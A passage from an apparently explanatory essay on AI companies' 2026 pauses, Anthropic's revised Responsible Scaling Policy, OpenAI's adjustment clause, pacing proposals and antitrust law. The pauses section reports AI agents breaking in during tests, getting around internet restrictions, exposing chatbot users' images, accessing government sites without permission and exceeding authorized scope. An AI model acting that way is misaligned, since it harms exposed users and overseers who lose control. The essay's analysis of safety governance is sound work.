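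If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from customers or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights. It also promised to "pause training" any new model that was at least as capable until it had better protection against theft.

The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and no outsider had to agree. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk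 and press the American government to act.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic's remaining promise to pause is in an appendix, and it covers two cases. As long as Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy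 at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A developer has the most to lose by pausing alone in such a race, as in the two-developer game, and such a race may also be the most likely situation.

The promises also apply only to models that could fit two years of AI progress into one, a threshold that METR's findings suggest Anthropic is near. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. The July revision clarifies that the threshold isn't crossed if AI is merely making up for a slowdown in other research. This is reasonable, but it shows how much the promises depend on definitions that the company can change.

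Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is stricter in some respects. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because competitors would create similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, and an outsider must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. This review is an audit, but it can't block a release. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic added in April that it may consider pausing even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover.

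### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which gave unclear results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

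Anthropic also wrote that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that described security against the most capable government hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the policy's purpose.

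The ambiguity of the tests is a weak reason to drop the promise, since the old policy already specified what Anthropic should do when it was unsure. The RAND report gives a better reason. If nobody can provide the required security, keeping a promise to wait for it would mean stopping indefinitely, and Anthropic believes that the least careful developers would then set the pace of development. But some people wanted the promise because it might have stopped the company.

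Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

In Anthropic's defense, it had warned readers in the footnote, it announced the change openly, and a promise it expects to break would be worth little. But the footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards only once a competitor was creating a serious danger. Anthropic removed the general promise before that happened, and admitted in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

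### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

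Critics say the clause invites a race to the bottom, because one careless company can lower the standard for everyone else. Defenders can reply that safeguards on OpenAI's model do little good once criminals can get the same help elsewhere, and that the public announcement would at least let people object.

The last condition could require very little of OpenAI. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, users can remove that model's safeguards, so even weak safeguards at OpenAI would be more protective.

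Judging each developer's contribution to the total risk separately is also misleading. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9 percent. If one developer relaxes its safeguards and doubles its own risk, the total rises to about 5.9 percent, which it may consider a small increase. If all five reason this way and double their own risk, the total rises to about 9.6 percent.

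### When the companies held back

Despite these exceptions, both companies interrupted their work several times in 2026.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training for deployment, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until August 28 | Over |
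| Anthropic's riskier training environments and external hacking tests, August | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks for the training environments | No general suspension of training |
| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models, September | An agent got around internet restrictions, among other incidents | Unknown | Unclear |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests | No new date | Postponed, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |
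| Early training of Anthropic's next major model, November | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks | Continuing until January |

OpenAI's August pause came at a commercially awkward time, just before it launched Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked its new caution to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety. The two-week figure comes from OpenAI. Anthropic described its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

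The incidents behind OpenAI's September pause were more varied. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, an agent in a training exercise reached a public chatbot service and exposed users' images, and agents also accessed government websites without permission. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It has since released new models, but these may rely on training from before the pause.

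News reports in September described GPT-6.1 Astra as shelved. In November OpenAI wrote that it had postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If OpenAI had meant to launch the model in October, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra instead, which is less than the three months a serious audit might take.

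Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence of restraint because the company wasn't reacting to an accident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models and will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Its shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so investors could punish it immediately. Anthropic will extend the delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

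The company has moved dozens of employees to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

Each company decided for itself when to stop and what counted as stopping. No outsider is known to have confirmed any of these pauses. METR's six employees arrived at Anthropic in October, so they could probably tell if the company started the postponed training early. OpenAI's assessors have narrower access, and Webtekno points out that outsiders can't check the internal data OpenAI has published.

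Pausing a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. Exame, citing Axios, reports that employees at both companies find some unreleased models harder to control, and that people there have discussed keeping future models in-house. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping them in-house wouldn't remove the risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also experimental.

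### The employees' letter

On July 28, soon after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to control how fast automated AI research advances. It doesn't ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter argues that no company or country can slow things down alone.

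According to Notebookcheck, the letter's signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed it as companies. It committed nobody to anything, but it's unusual for senior people at rival companies to ask the government for the means to slow all their companies down.

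The government was already slowing some developers. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. These delays were closer to a real deployment standard than anything in the letter, but the government gave companies few rules they could use to predict them.

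### Amodei's essays and the replies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among developers that progress might have to slow, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by September Sam Altman was discussing with OpenAI's staff whether to coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors.

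In "We Must Pace the Frontier," published on September 12, Amodei proposed that companies bring in embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to bringing in embedded evaluators, the one step it could take alone.

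Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Trump signed the voluntary Accord and agreed to an AI dialogue with China, but he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

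In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, but he now wants a federal law to cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the general pace of the frontier. According to UA.News, his proposal would require companies to assess a model before using it internally and, as in his June proposal, let a regulator ban a dangerous release. Anthropic had already planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

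Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but leading also speeds up the field. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and considers even Anthropic's best practices inadequate.

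OpenAI replied within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage of their September pause as a reason for common standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want limits on how far AI can surpass people, and that the industry could raise these limits as safeguards improve. The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its models.

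Altman and Brockman suggested that a common benchmark could include perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on which OpenAI had released data. But Pachocki has acknowledged that laboratories would find it hard to compare their perplexity scores, and that the measure misses improvements from models' step-by-step reasoning, according to Webtekno. Altman and Brockman also did not propose anyone to enforce the limits. OpenAI's plan would therefore leave each company relying on its rivals' word, the problem that common standards are meant to solve.

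### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law even if they have good reasons. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to restrict what they sell. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

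A company can pause on its own without violating antitrust law. It can probably also publish a policy that depends on its competitors' conduct, as Anthropic did. But if two chief executives agree by phone that neither will release a stronger model before March, customers could sue both companies for three times their losses.

Even a public offer carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts, of using a conference call with investors to invite its only major rival to end a price war, and the company settled. A promise to pause if a particular rival does the same might attract similar attention, although the commission would have to consider the promise's very different purpose.

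If the government sets the standard, the companies are obeying a law instead of an agreement with each other. They can also lobby for that law together, since antitrust law protects joint petitions to the government. An informal arrangement with officials gives them less protection. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the case the next year without taking action, but the companies had to defend themselves until then.

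An independent standards body reduces antitrust risk only if rivals don't control it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't lobbying protected from antitrust liability. An AI standards body would carry less legal risk if experts without a stake in any developer wrote the standard and each company decided separately whether to adopt it.

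The content of the standard matters too. If a body required a developer's monitoring system to catch 95 percent of staged escape attempts before the company used a new model, developers could still compete to pass the test first. An agreement to keep models below a certain capability level looks more like a limit on output, so OpenAI's proposal would be easier to defend if a government adopted it.

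### China and open-weight developers

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would give China the lead. Amodei shares some of this concern because he believes democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He proposes using export controls to preserve a lead, and then using part of that lead to be careful.

Pausing while competitors continue works for short delays. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of its closest Chinese rival, which keeps advancing at its usual speed. A six-week pause would use up less than a fifth of the lead, while an eight-month pause would use up all of it. The developer loses less of its lead if the rival relies partly on copying American models, because the pause leaves the rival with nothing new to copy. If half the rival's progress comes from stolen secrets or from distillation (training one model on another's answers), it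 gains only about three weeks during a six-week pause.

Time spent on security could protect a developer's lead as well as the public. The lead is also worth less if the developer can't control the model that provides it. Neither point resolves the worry about a years-long pause, which would need China's cooperation.

Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights, pose a different problem because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. A pause by Anthropic or OpenAI also gives these developers time to catch up. Willison, a programmer and blogger, discusses the employees' letter alongside a dispute that summer in which Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but denied ever wanting a ban on open-weight models. Companies that sell access to closed models also have a commercial reason to worry about free ones, so their warnings deserve some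 suspicion.

A delay can be useful even if open models later reach the same level. The partners who got Anthropic's Mythos model early could look for flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. A delay helps less against biological weapons, because a few months is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

American law could cover domestic open-weight developers, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights abroad. An agreement with China would have to cover the publication of weights as well as the pace of training, and each side would want to verify the other's compliance. Such verification would take the highest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of audit, which doesn't exist yet.
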